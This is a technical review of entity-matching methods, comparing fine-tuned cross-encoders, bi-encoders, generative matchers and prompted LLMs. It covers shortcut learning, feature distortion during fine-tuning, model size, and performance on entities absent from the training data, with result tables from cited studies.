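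Models of different sizes may also have differed in learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Zhang and colleagues chose a separate rate for every combination of architecture, version and size, using a small sample drawn from all nine datasets. A rate that suits this mixture might make a model more likely to rely on the title rule for the films. Trying several learning rates at each size on the film data would show whether the effect of size persists.

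Some of the labels may also be wrong. If many of the same-title pairs labeled "non-matches" are the same film, as the example above seems to be, then some of the larger models' false alarms are correct answers. The smallest cross-encoder would then have learned a convention of this dataset, such as treating different years as different films. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which was not fine-tuned and so can't have learned a title rule from the training pairs, scored 87.2 on the films, in the same range as the larger fine-tuned models. Larger models may also have learned more before fine-tuning about what makes two films the same, and fine-tuning on 1,309 pairs may not fully override it.

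All the models belong to one family, so studies of other models are also relevant. The closest comparisons fine-tune models of several sizes on data with a spurious cue. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) added several such cues to restaurant and shop reviews, including the word "honestly", which appeared in every five-star training review and no one-star ones. One test set kept this pattern and another reversed it. In all twelve combinations of cue and dataset, BERT lost more F1 from the reversal than the much larger Llama 2 7B. However, Llama 2 13B lost more than the 7B model in eight of the twelve.

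The results vary widely between models and datasets. "Honestly" lowered the 7B model's score by 4 points on the reviews and the 13B model's by 56, while on a set of emotion labels the drops were 32 and 11 points. The 13B model also scored below BERT on most of the ordinary review tests, so its training may have gone badly. The effect of cue strength was clearer. Zhou and colleagues found that models usually lost less when the cue was more weakly linked to the label in the training data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that a stronger spurious correlation often, but not always, made models worse.

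Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, planted a subtler cue. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models to complete facts, such as the country a place belongs to, and gave each subject area its own sentence pattern. They then tested the same kinds of facts in a pattern from another area. The models should have managed this easily, because the patterns carry no information about the answer. Instead, their scores dropped sharply:

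| OLMo-2 model | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 7B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 13B | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The largest model did slightly worse than the smallest, but the middle one did best. That isn't a trend in either direction.

Murray and colleagues covered a much wider range of sizes, using the versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which share the same fine-tuning data. They inserted learned cues into prompts and measured how much the answers changed. For instance, the phrase "Write a Python function" made the models reply with code alone, without their usual introduction. The 8B model followed the cues most consistently, which is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues' claim implies. But all three sizes had clearly learned the cues, and there was no other obvious pattern.

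Zhang and colleagues support their claim by citing an older study, *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). It prompted models, without fine-tuning them, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" doesn't imply that "the professor recommended the bankers", even though it contains those words in that order. With three worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on sentence pairs of this type fell from 59.5% at 7B to 12.4% at 13B and 3.1% at 70B.

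The 70B model also got 99.8% right on the pairs where the second sentence does follow, so it was answering "it follows" to almost everything. A general preference for that answer would produce the same numbers as a shortcut based on shared words. The apparently strong effect of size in this study also depends heavily on the prompt. Without the worked examples, the 70B model was the best of the three on these traps, at 53.8%. It was also the best, at 54.0%, when the prompt included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

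Newer work on the same task found that model size had almost no effect, while the choice of benchmark had a far bigger one. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from the sentences and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy models kept. On MNLI, an older benchmark in which words such as "not" often give away the answer, OLMo 3 kept 68% at 7B and 70% at 32B. On ANLI, whose creators asked people to write sentences that would fool strong models, it kept 14% and 19% at the same sizes. Because the old test items might have been in the pretraining data, they also had new ones written. All eight large models they tested kept more of their accuracy on new items in MNLI's style than on new items without MNLI's known cues.

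The best evidence for the claim comes from images. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match pictures to text, again without fine-tuning. One task was to tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, might point to the wrong answer. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of car, background and object each model handled worst. When only model size differed, larger models scored 4.2 points lower on average, but the results were very mixed, with the larger model ahead in 12 comparisons and behind in 13. Training data predicted accuracy better than size did. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size.

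These results don't fit a general rule that larger models rely more on shortcuts, or the more optimistic idea that scale removes them. For someone fine-tuning a matcher, adding a few dozen well-chosen counterexamples seems safer than switching to a bigger or smaller model.

### What this means for new entities

Zhang and colleagues' two rebalancing experiments changed how often different films share a title and how often matching book records have familiar combinations of attributes. Neither experiment was specifically about new entities. A model could make the same mistakes on films and books from its training data if the pairs changed in the same way.

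New entities can still trigger this kind of failure, because they often change how reliable a cue is. Suppose every phone series in the training data came in a single storage size. Two listings with the same series name then nearly always describe the same product, and a matcher can learn to accept them on that basis. If a new series comes in three sizes, and shops list each equally often, two random listings from it describe the same product only a third of the time. The matcher still applies its rule and merges the three products into one. A film remake or a new edition of a textbook could cause the same error. The book experiment suggests how recall could suffer too, for example if a new supplier leaves out the model number or splits it across two fields.

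As in the film results, Ditto raised more false alarms on new products in WDC Products but didn't miss more matches. One possible explanation is that it learned which words separate similar products in the training data, then accepted similar new products as matches because different words separate those.

Comparing Ditto's false-positive rates on familiar and new products, using only non-matches that share a brand and product line, would help explain why new products are harder. If the rates were equal, new products would be harder only because more of their non-matches share those features. If the rate were still higher for new products, the model would be missing something about the products themselves. Zhang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report results for such subgroups, along with precision and recall, instead of a single F1 score.

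## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Before fine-tuning, a model such as RoBERTa or Qwen3 has processed text about far more products, films and books than any matching dataset contains. Fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled pairs can still leave it with a rule as narrow as "same title, same film". One reason is that the loss doesn't reward keeping knowledge that the training pairs don't require. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning can also make good pretrained knowledge harder to use on unfamiliar inputs, even when the training data contains no misleading cue.

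### How a new head can distort good features

The features of an input are the numbers that the pretrained layers compute from it, such as Ditto's vector $h$ for a pair of records. Kumar and colleagues analyse a model simple enough for exact results. A matrix $B$ turns the input $x$ into features, and a head $v$ turns these into the output $v^\top B x$. Pretraining has already made $B$ good, but the head starts out random or at zero. If the correct output is $y$, the error is $e = v^\top B x - y$, and one training step on the squared error changes $B$ by

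$$\Delta B = -2\eta\, e\, v\, x^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The change grows with the error, and an untrained head makes large errors, so the pretrained weights move a lot while the head is still poor. They don't move evenly, though. If $u$ is an input direction that no training example covers, then $x^\top u = 0$ for every training example and $\Delta B\,u = 0$. The features change in the directions that the training data covers and stay as they were in the others. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. The head meanwhile adapts to the changed features, so it no longer suits the unchanged ones.

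A small invented example shows the effect. The correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and pretraining has produced the feature $x_1 + x_2$, which the head only needs to double. But $x_2$ is zero in all the training examples. (In a matcher, $x_1$ might stand for a difference in edition number, which the training pairs contain, and $x_2$ for a difference in storage size, which they don't.) Gradient descent in very small steps, with the head starting at zero, ends up here:

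| What is trained | Feature | Head | Output for $x_1 = 1$ | Output for $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Everything | $1.60x_1 + x_2$ | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Head first, then everything | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three fit the training data perfectly. Training everything at once reaches the target partly by increasing the feature's response to $x_1$, so the head stops growing at 1.25, which is too small for $x_2$. Training the head first leaves no error, so the features don't change afterward.

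That is the remedy Kumar and colleagues propose. They tested it on ten image datasets that differ from the training images, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches. The average accuracies were:

| What is trained | Images like the training data | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

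Stopping training earlier didn't remove the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to pick the best stopping point, full fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training only the head.

Results on the individual tests varied widely around the averages. Two of the ten tests resemble the problem of unseen entities, because they keep the classes and replace their members. In one of these, the model trains on black bears and sloth bears and must recognise brown bears and polar bears as bears. Full fine-tuning scored 4.4 points lower than training only the head on that test and 2.5 points lower on the other, compared with 24 points lower on the test where the model trains on sketches. Full fine-tuning beat head-only training by almost ten points on a test set built to closely resemble the training data, and also beat it on the bear test when the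 pretrained features were worse. The argument therefore holds only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large, and new products from the same kinds of shops may not be a large shift.

Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the features moved. On the animal images, the average distance was 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The shifted images' features moved less, as predicted, but the difference was small. Training the head first reduced both distances to about 0.001.

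### The same remedy in language models

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, tried the remedy on RoBERTa. They trained it to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews and tested it on three other sentiment datasets. They also tried LoRA, a cheaper method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. The accuracies were:

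| What is trained | Amazon | DynaSent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| Head only | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Head first, then everything | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 |
| Head first, then LoRA | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 |

Training the head first protected the features, as intended. On all four datasets, they moved only a seventh to a tenth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning. But accuracy on the three shifted datasets rose by an average of only 0.7 points, and with LoRA it fell by more than three. Tomihari and Sato see the results as support for the remedy, but the gains over ordinary fine-tuning are at most about one standard deviation between runs. In this test, preserving the features was largely unrelated to handling unfamiliar text.

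Training only the head, which worked well on shifted images, did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all four datasets here. RoBERTa's frozen vectors evidently don't contain the answer in a form a linear head can extract, so one of the argument's two conditions isn't met.

The experiment also differs from the simple model in how much each part of the network changes. In ordinary fine-tuning, the size of RoBERTa's new head hardly changed (0.951 before, 0.950 after), and on a small dataset that Tomihari and Sato plotted, its vectors stayed almost where they had started. Nearly all the adaptation happened in the pretrained layers, which adjusted to a head that was close to random. This is partly because the head's weights were small. The head computes $z = Wh + b$, so when $W$ is small, the features $h$ must change more to produce a given change in $z$. Training the head first increased its size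 to about 120, so tiny changes in the features were then enough.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), keeping a model's pretrained features during fine-tuning helped a little, but giving it better ones helped more. The experiment used ten versions of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, whose pretraining differed only in the random seed. Fine-tuning taught them facts about invented people, cities and countries. They were then tested on questions that required combining two facts. For each person in the test, the models had learned both facts but had never seen them combined. After ordinary fine-tuning, the worst version answered 22% correctly. A penalty for moving away from its own pretrained features raised this to between 24 and 29%, depending on the layer, while pulling its features towards those of a better version raised it to 40%.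 Because the models had already learned about the people in the test, these results are better evidence about new combinations of facts than about new entities.

### What changes in BERT when it learns to match

Unlike these experiments, *Analyzing How BERT Performs Entity Matching* (Paganelli, Del Buono and colleagues, 2022) involved matching records. It compared BERT before and after fine-tuning on twelve standard matching datasets. With BERT frozen and only a small classifier trained on top, the average F1 was about 80. Fine-tuning the whole model raised it to between 88 and 89. On Walmart-Amazon, F1 rose from between 55 and 60 to about 79. The two versions used different classifiers, so the gain isn't purely due to the changed features, but it suggests that BERT's original vectors, like RoBERTa's, are a poor basis for the task.

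Each of BERT's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which compute weights that determine how much each word's new vector draws on every other word in the input. Paganelli and colleagues compared these weights before and after fine-tuning and found the largest differences in the last layers. The early layers, which other research links to general properties of language, changed less.

Fine-tuning also made the word vectors of the two records more similar overall, whether or not the records matched. Vectors from matching pairs remained more similar than those from non-matching pairs.

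Before fine-tuning, BERT already related the two records to each other, mainly in its last three layers. In many attention heads, the words of an attribute attended strongly to the same attribute in the other record, such as title to title or price to price. Fine-tuning made this pattern rarer, especially in the last three layers, even though it looks like the beginning of a comparison.

Paganelli and colleagues then removed attention heads from the fine-tuned model and measured F1 again. Removing heads at random made little difference. Removing those that most often linked corresponding attributes sharply reduced F1, in many cases after only five of the 144 heads were removed. On several datasets, removing more brought F1 close to zero. They observed that fewer heads link these attributes after fine-tuning, and they conclude that the model depends more on the heads that still do. That conclusion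 is plausible, but these heads may matter for some other reason, because removing a head removes everything it computes, and removing heads chosen by a standard measure of importance also greatly reduced F1.

The title or name usually contributed most to the model's decision. In the bibliographic data, the summary token drew mostly on titles in matching pairs of records and on authors in non-matching ones. Pairs of words with similar meanings played a surprisingly small part. They received less attention after fine-tuning than before, and their similarity had little relation to how much they affected the output. The fine-tuned model doesn't seem to search the records for synonyms, and Paganelli and colleagues suggest that it relies on wider context involving several words and attributes at once.

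That description fits equally well a model that compares whole titles in context and one that recognises a known product from its title. The results can't distinguish the two because the datasets used the usual random splits, in which most test records also occur in training. Repeating the removal experiment on a test set of new products would help distinguish them. If the attention heads that link corresponding attributes perform a general comparison, removing them should reduce performance on new products at least as much as on familiar ones.

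### A new head or the existing one

A generative matcher avoids the untrained head altogether. To predict the next word, a language model multiplies its final vector $h$ by a stored vector $w_k$ for each word $k$ in its vocabulary. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are therefore

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})\cdot h,$$

which has the same form as a cross-encoder's $z_1 - z_0$, apart from the constant. The difference is in where the weights come from. A cross-encoder's are random at first, while $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ have been part of the model throughout pretraining. Asked whether two records describe the same thing, the model may give a sensible answer before the first training step, so its errors start out smaller and the layers below have less reason to move. According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language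 Models* (2026), earlier work found that a meaningful prompt is critical if fine-tuning is to behave like a small, nearly linear adjustment of the pretrained model.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* that Kumar and colleagues' argument is limited to randomly initialised heads, whereas some studies that found strong generalisation in fine-tuned language models had reused the pretrained head. They reused it too when they trained models with LoRA on 128 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 96.1% on the dataset it was trained on and 86.0% on a related one. On PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning, it scored 49.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Keeping the pretrained head therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can distinguish similarly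 worded texts with different meanings.

Few experiments have changed only the output format. In one that did, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained models with 400 million parameters to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, either through a new head or by generating a verdict. The two methods performed similarly on test data like the training data. Generating a verdict didn't prevent false positives, as both kinds of model wrongly flagged at least 27% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 2 to 3% for a prompted model with 8 billion parameters. The size difference may explain some of that gap.

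The earlier comparisons that Alderete and colleagues review had mixed results. Reusing the language-modelling head worked better with few labelled examples, but its advantage shrank as the data grew. In another comparison, which used LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, a new head beat generated answers by 5 to 43 points.

### Training on one dataset and matching on another

For entity matching, the best comparison is in the Qwen3 experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Every fine-tuned generative matcher gave "yes" or "no" as its first word, so it differed from the cross-encoder mainly in the output head. To see how much of the training carried over, they trained the 8-billion-parameter matchers on each of the nine datasets and tested them on the other eight. For a source dataset $s$ and a target dataset $t$, they define

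$$\text{Retention}(s,t) = 100 \cdot \frac{F_1(\text{trained on } s,\ \text{tested on } t)}{F_1(\text{trained on } t,\ \text{tested on } t)}.$$

A retention of 100 means that training on the other dataset worked as well as training on the target itself. Over all 72 combinations, the results were:

| Matcher | Mean F1 | Mean retention | Median retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 30.3 | 36.9 | 28.8 |
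| Cross-encoder | 64.9 | 79.1 | 83.0 |
| Generative | 73.8 | 83.6 | 88.4 |

The bi-encoders' average of 30.3 is about what answering "match" every time would score, judging by the share of matches in each dataset. Yet these bi-encoders started from a version of Qwen3 made for comparing texts. Before any fine-tuning, its vectors already separated matches from non-matches well on all nine datasets, at least in the smallest size. On the book records, for example, a randomly chosen matching pair had more similar vectors than a randomly chosen non-matching pair 86% of the time.

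Training on one dataset may have ruined this general sense of similarity, which would be a severe form of feature distortion. A simpler possibility is that the vectors are still good but the threshold is wrong. A bi-encoder needs a similarity threshold, and one that suits long product descriptions may accept or reject nearly every pair in a table of short titles. Measuring how well the fine-tuned vectors rank the pairs in each target dataset, which requires no threshold, would distinguish between the two explanations.

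Retention also depends on the score in its denominator. On the books, the cross-encoders' mean retention was 141.2. Their F1 when trained on the books themselves was only 65.1, so training on other datasets must have given a higher F1, about 92 on average. The generative matchers' mean retention on the books was 104.3, or an F1 of about 95. The cross-encoders' low score when trained on the books raises their overall mean retention and makes them look better at transfer than they are. Without the books as a target, their mean retention drops to 71, against 81 for the generative matchers.

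The choice of training data also mattered. The two WDC Products datasets were particularly good sources for both designs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the datasets' many difficult and varied corner cases.

Like any cross-dataset test, though, this one doesn't isolate the effect of new entities. When only the products are new, generative matchers lose nearly all of their advantage. On the WDC Products test sets where every product was new, after training on the same kind of data, the 8-billion-parameter generative matcher beat the cross-encoder by 0.2 points on the easier version and 0.7 on the harder one. The bi-encoder trailed the cross-encoder by 12.5 and 13.8 points. For new products in a familiar format, reading both records together mattered much more than the type of output head.

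### Do generative matchers keep a prior about identity?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a cross-encoder has to learn an entirely dataset-specific classifier, while a generative matcher adapts a decision process already in the language model. In their view, the generative matcher keeps "broader priors about entity identity", meaning general knowledge of what makes two descriptions refer to the same thing. They infer this from the transfer scores and acknowledge that they did not isolate the contribution of the language-modelling head.

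Some of their own results fit the explanation poorly. The cross-encoders that averaged about 92 on the books also had new heads, so a new head doesn't prevent a matcher from learning something general. The combination of a new head and that particular training data apparently held back the cross-encoder trained on the books. In the ordinary tests, generative matchers that started from the version of Qwen3 retrained to produce vectors for comparing texts averaged 86.4, and those that started from the original language model averaged 86.3. If the generative design worked because the original model could already answer questions in words, one would expect the retrained version to do worse. Those tests didn't involve transfer, though, so repeating the transfer experiment with both versions would be a more direct check.

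A badly placed threshold could also explain some of the cross-encoders' losses, if the threshold was set on the source dataset. Generative matchers don't need a threshold because they output the likelier word. Setting each cross-encoder's threshold with a few labelled target pairs would show how much of the losses this explains.

Based on the equation for "yes" and "no", one could test the head itself more cleanly by building a cross-encoder whose two rows of weights start as copies of $w_{\text{no}}$ and $w_{\text{yes}}$. It would get the generative matcher's exact prompt and be compared with a cross-encoder whose rows start at random. A third version could train its random head first, following Kumar and colleagues. One could also fine-tune a generative matcher to answer "no" for matches and "yes" for non-matches. The architecture and the head would be the same, but the pretrained meaning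 of the answers would conflict with the task. If transfer got much worse, that would be good evidence that the pretrained meaning matters. It would also help to know how the original Qwen3 model scores on each dataset with a prompt alone, since fine-tuning can only preserve a prior the model already had.

These tests would show whether the head matters, but not what knowledge it preserves. Researchers often look for such knowledge by probing, which means freezing the model and training a simple classifier on the vectors from one of its layers. Here, they would train the probe to separate matches from non-matches on one dataset and test it on another. If a probe trained on the model before fine-tuning transferred well, the model would contain something like a general notion of identity. Comparing probes after fine-tuning would show whether generative matchers preserve more of that notion than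 cross-encoders do.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. To test whether it does, a researcher can run the matcher on two pairs of records that differ in a single detail, such as "128GB" or "256GB" in the second record, so that one pair matches and the other doesn't. The researcher then copies the internal vectors for the storage size from one run into the other, layer by layer, to find where the answer flips. If the matcher compares records in a general way, the answer should flip at similar layers for familiar and new products. If it recognises products instead, copying the storage size should have less effect on the familiar ones, and copying the vectors for the product's name should have more.

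There is some evidence that interventions on a model's internal features reveal more about unfamiliar data than probes do. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) compares ways of predicting whether a model's answer will be correct after a change such as added typos or a different currency format. Methods that used features known to affect the model's answer were more reliable than methods that used other features, and one of them gave the best predictions in eight of ten settings.

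## Whether prompted generative models avoid the failure

A model that works from a prompt alone has no fine-tuning pairs, so it can't do worse on entities missing from them. It may still match new entities poorly, and it may do better on products that appeared in its pretraining data than on ones that didn't. There is plenty of evidence on how prompted models compare with fine-tuned ones, though several of the comparisons are less fair than they look, and much less evidence on how prompted models handle entities that are entirely new to them.

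### ChatGPT against a fine-tuned RoBERTa

In *Using ChatGPT for Entity Matching*, Peeters and Bizer (2023) gave the March 2023 version of ChatGPT 433 pairs of offers from WDC Products, covering 50 products with 80% corner cases. Fifty of the pairs were matches. ChatGPT reached an F1 of 82.35 when asked, without examples, whether two descriptions refer to the same real-world product. RoBERTa needed about 2,000 labelled pairs to reach a similar F1 (82.72), and reached 89.32 with about 20,000.

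The two models scored similarly but made opposite errors. ChatGPT found 49 of the 50 matches but accepted 20 non-matches. RoBERTa, with 2,000 training pairs, found 40 matches and wrongly accepted six or seven non-matches. The test is so small that accepting one more non-match would have lowered ChatGPT's F1 by 0.7 points. Across 14 versions of the prompt, some of which added the brand or price, its F1 ranged from 66 to 86.

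RoBERTa also had an advantage, because its training pairs contained other offers for the products in the test. Peeters and Bizer didn't test RoBERTa on new products. They argue that ChatGPT's zero-shot score is in effect a score on new products, whereas earlier work had shown that fine-tuned models perform worse on them.

Adding four written rules to the prompt (for example, that matching products must have the same brand if the records give one) raised ChatGPT's F1 to 88.29 without any labelled pairs. Adding the 20 most similar labelled pairs from the training set raised it to 90.20, but those examples could include offers for the products being compared. When Peeters and Bizer chose examples at random and left those products out, the best score was 86.24.

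### Matchers trained on other datasets

In the larger study of prompting mentioned earlier, Peeters and colleagues compared six LLMs with RoBERTa and Ditto on six datasets. On WDC Products, again with 80% corner cases, GPT-4 scored 89.61 zero-shot, while Ditto scored 84.90 after fine-tuning on 2,500 pairs from the benchmark. GPT-4 also beat the better of the two fine-tuned models by 4.5 points on Abt-Buy and 2.7 on Walmart-Amazon. It trailed by 3.7 points on Amazon-Google and by 0.7 and 4.5 on two datasets of research papers.

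Peeters and colleagues then took the copies of RoBERTa and Ditto that they had fine-tuned on the other five datasets and ran them on the WDC test set, where all the products were new to them:

| Fine-tuned on | Kind of record | RoBERTa | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDC Products | products | 77.53 | 84.90 |
| Abt-Buy | products | 55.52 | 48.74 |
| Walmart-Amazon | products | 36.46 | 31.55 |
| Amazon-Google | software | 31.00 | 33.12 |
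| DBLP-Scholar | papers | 29.64 | 32.82 |
| DBLP-ACM | papers | 16.25 | 29.00 |

They take these drops as evidence that such matchers are closely fitted to the entities in their training data. But the products are equally new in all five lower rows, where scores range from 16 to 56, so something else must cause that spread. Any cross-dataset test changes more than the entities. For example, a model trained on DBLP-ACM has learned from titles, authors, venues and years, and then has to judge brands, prices and part numbers.

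Seven of the ten transferred scores are also below 34.4, the score from answering "match" every time on this test set. In WDC Products' own test of new products, where the kind of data stays the same, Ditto lost only 4.6 points at this level of difficulty with the medium training set. When transferred, it lost between 36 and 56 points. New entities probably account for a small part of that larger loss.

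The LLMs' advantage is also slightly weaker than Peeters and colleagues state. They write that every LLM beat the best transferred matcher by at least 8 points, but in their table the open model Mixtral reaches only 53.37 with its best prompt, below the 55.52 of the RoBERTa trained on Abt-Buy. The other five LLMs beat that RoBERTa by 14 to 34 points.

### The same new products for every model

A fairer comparison would fine-tune the matchers on some products and then test every model on other products from the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues provide one. Besides the fine-tuned models already described, they ran GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with a plain yes-or-no question and no examples. All the products in these two test sets are absent from the fine-tuning data:

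| Matcher | 20% corner cases | 80% corner cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted | 87.3 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, generative, fine-tuned | 88.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, cross-encoder, fine-tuned | 88.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, cross-encoder, fine-tuned | 84.8 | 77.0 |
| Ditto, fine-tuned | 76.4 | 57.9 |

Prompted GPT-4.1-mini beat Ditto on new entities by 11 points on the easier version and 24 on the harder one. But the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 matchers, which also had to generalise from a limited set of training products, are best treated as tied with GPT-4.1-mini, because their leads of 1.0 to 1.7 points aren't much bigger than the variation between training runs. Even the smallest Qwen3 cross-encoder beat Ditto by 8 and 19 points. Much of Ditto's weakness on new products therefore seems to come from the older, smaller model it is built on, and less from fine-tuning itself.

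Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage on datasets with the usual random splits. The 8-billion-parameter generative matcher scored 94.4 on Abt-Buy and 95.0 on DBLP-Scholar, compared with 87.2 and 87.4 for GPT-4.1-mini. Its lead of 7 to 8 points on these datasets shrinks to under 2 on new products. Familiar entities could explain the difference, and so could labelling conventions, if the two datasets have quirks that a model can only learn from their own examples. WDC Products takes its labels from product identifiers, which probably leaves less room for such quirks.

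GPT-4.1-mini had the highest F1 on the book records, at 94.0. It had no training pairs for these records, so it couldn't adapt to particular combinations of attributes as the fine-tuned cross-encoders did.

A larger prompted model might do better on the new products. GPT-4's score of 89.61 can't be compared directly with the scores in the table, because its test set has 3.8 non-matches per match and the new-product test sets have 8. If GPT-4's precision and recall were both about 90%, the formula used earlier for Ditto would give an F1 of about 85 at 8 non-matches per match. That would be roughly one point above the best Qwen3 matcher on the harder version, but the two models were tested on different products.

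### How much depends on the question

The LLM scores above are each model's best out of ten prompts, and Peeters and colleagues compared the prompts on the test set itself. Someone with no labelled data couldn't make that choice. On WDC Products the F1 scores were:

| Model | Training data up to | Worst prompt | Average | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | September 2021 | 77.4 | 84.3 | 89.6 |
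| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 21.9 | 56.8 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | October 2023 | 16.9 | 51.7 | 81.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | September 2022 | 23.9 | 50.0 | 69.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | not given | 8.4 | 28.1 | 53.4 |

GPT-4's average is just below Ditto's 84.90, so with an arbitrary prompt it would have had no advantage over a matcher fine-tuned on this benchmark. Four of the other five models average below the 55.52 of the RoBERTa trained only on Abt-Buy. Averaged over all six datasets, GPT-4's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across prompts, compared with 6.2 to 18.5 for the other models.

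Asked whether two descriptions "refer to the same real-world entity", GPT-4o scored 87.02 when the prompt included an instruction to answer yes or no, and 23.86 when it didn't. Some of this difference probably has little to do with matching, because a correct reply such as "both listings describe the same drive" would have counted as an error for lacking the word "yes".

All six models came within 4 points of their best score on WDC Products when asked whether the descriptions "refer to the same real-world product" and told to answer yes or no. This prompt would be a sensible default, but it isn't always the best choice. In the earlier ChatGPT experiments, asking whether the two descriptions "match" usually worked better than the longer wording.

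Labelled examples in the prompt didn't reliably help either. They improved results for about 61% of the combinations of model and dataset. On WDC Products, GPT-4o's score rose to 91.74 with ten similar examples, but GPT-4's score fell with every kind of example.

### Training on every other dataset

Each transferred matcher in Peeters and colleagues' study was trained on a single dataset. *AnyMatch* (2024) describes a more generous test called "leave one dataset out", in which the matcher is trained on every available dataset except the one it is tested on. *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs* uses this test to compare GPT-4o-mini with Ditto and with Unicorn, another matcher built on a smaller pretrained model.

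The main subject of that paper is a system called CE-RAG4EM, which looks up related facts in Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and adds them to the prompt. In one example, two records describe the restaurant Yujean Kang's. One puts it in Los Angeles and calls it Asian, and the other puts it in Pasadena and calls it Chinese. GPT-4o-mini rejected the match until it also got the facts that Pasadena is in Los Angeles County and that a Chinese restaurant is a kind of Asian restaurant. Averaging the published scores over the nine datasets gives:

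| Matcher | Average F1 | F1 on WDC Products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, records only | 68.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Wikidata facts | 74.9 | 73.4 |
| Ditto, trained on the other eight datasets | 66.2 | 45.2 |
| Unicorn, trained on the other eight datasets | 75.3 | 70.0 |

Unicorn beat the plain prompt on eight of the nine datasets. It also scored slightly higher than the version with Wikidata facts, even though the results for that version come from whichever variant of CE-RAG4EM did best on each test set. A smaller fine-tuned model can therefore handle new entities in a new format, at least if it has trained on enough different datasets.

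The result also depends on the prompt. On DBLP-Scholar, GPT-4o-mini found only half the matches and had an F1 of 65.0. Peeters and colleagues got 86.1 from the same model and dataset with their best prompt, at about the same ratio of non-matches to matches. On DBLP-ACM, the corresponding F1 scores were 76.4 and 97.6. With the better prompts, GPT-4o-mini would have beaten Unicorn by 8 or 9 points on both datasets instead of losing by about 12. Any claim that one approach is better on unfamiliar data should therefore include the exact prompt.

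Wikidata can supply general facts about cities and cuisines for any restaurant, but it is unlikely to have an entry for something as new as a product launched last week.

### Later models

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025 and about a year behind the current leading models. The dataset has 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and lists of politicians, mostly labelled by full-time analysts. It is much more varied than the usual benchmarks, with 293 sources and names in several scripts.

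With zero-shot prompting, GPT-4o scored 99.0, GPT-5.2 Pro 98.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 95.5, compared with 91.3 for a rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions had used in production. Smith and colleagues suggest that performance on pair matching is approaching a practical ceiling.

However, 76.9% of the pairs are matches, so answering "match" every time already scores 87.0. A third of the pairs are matches by construction. When analysts merge two records of a politician, for example, the software also merges the records of the offices that the politician held. The published error rates make it possible to estimate what the same matchers would score with 8 non-matches per match, as in WDC Products:

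| Matcher | Reported F1 | Non-matches wrongly accepted | Estimated F1 with 8 non-matches per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 91.3 | 62% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 99.0 | 3.9% | 86 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5 | 5.6% | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5 | 2.6% | 87 |

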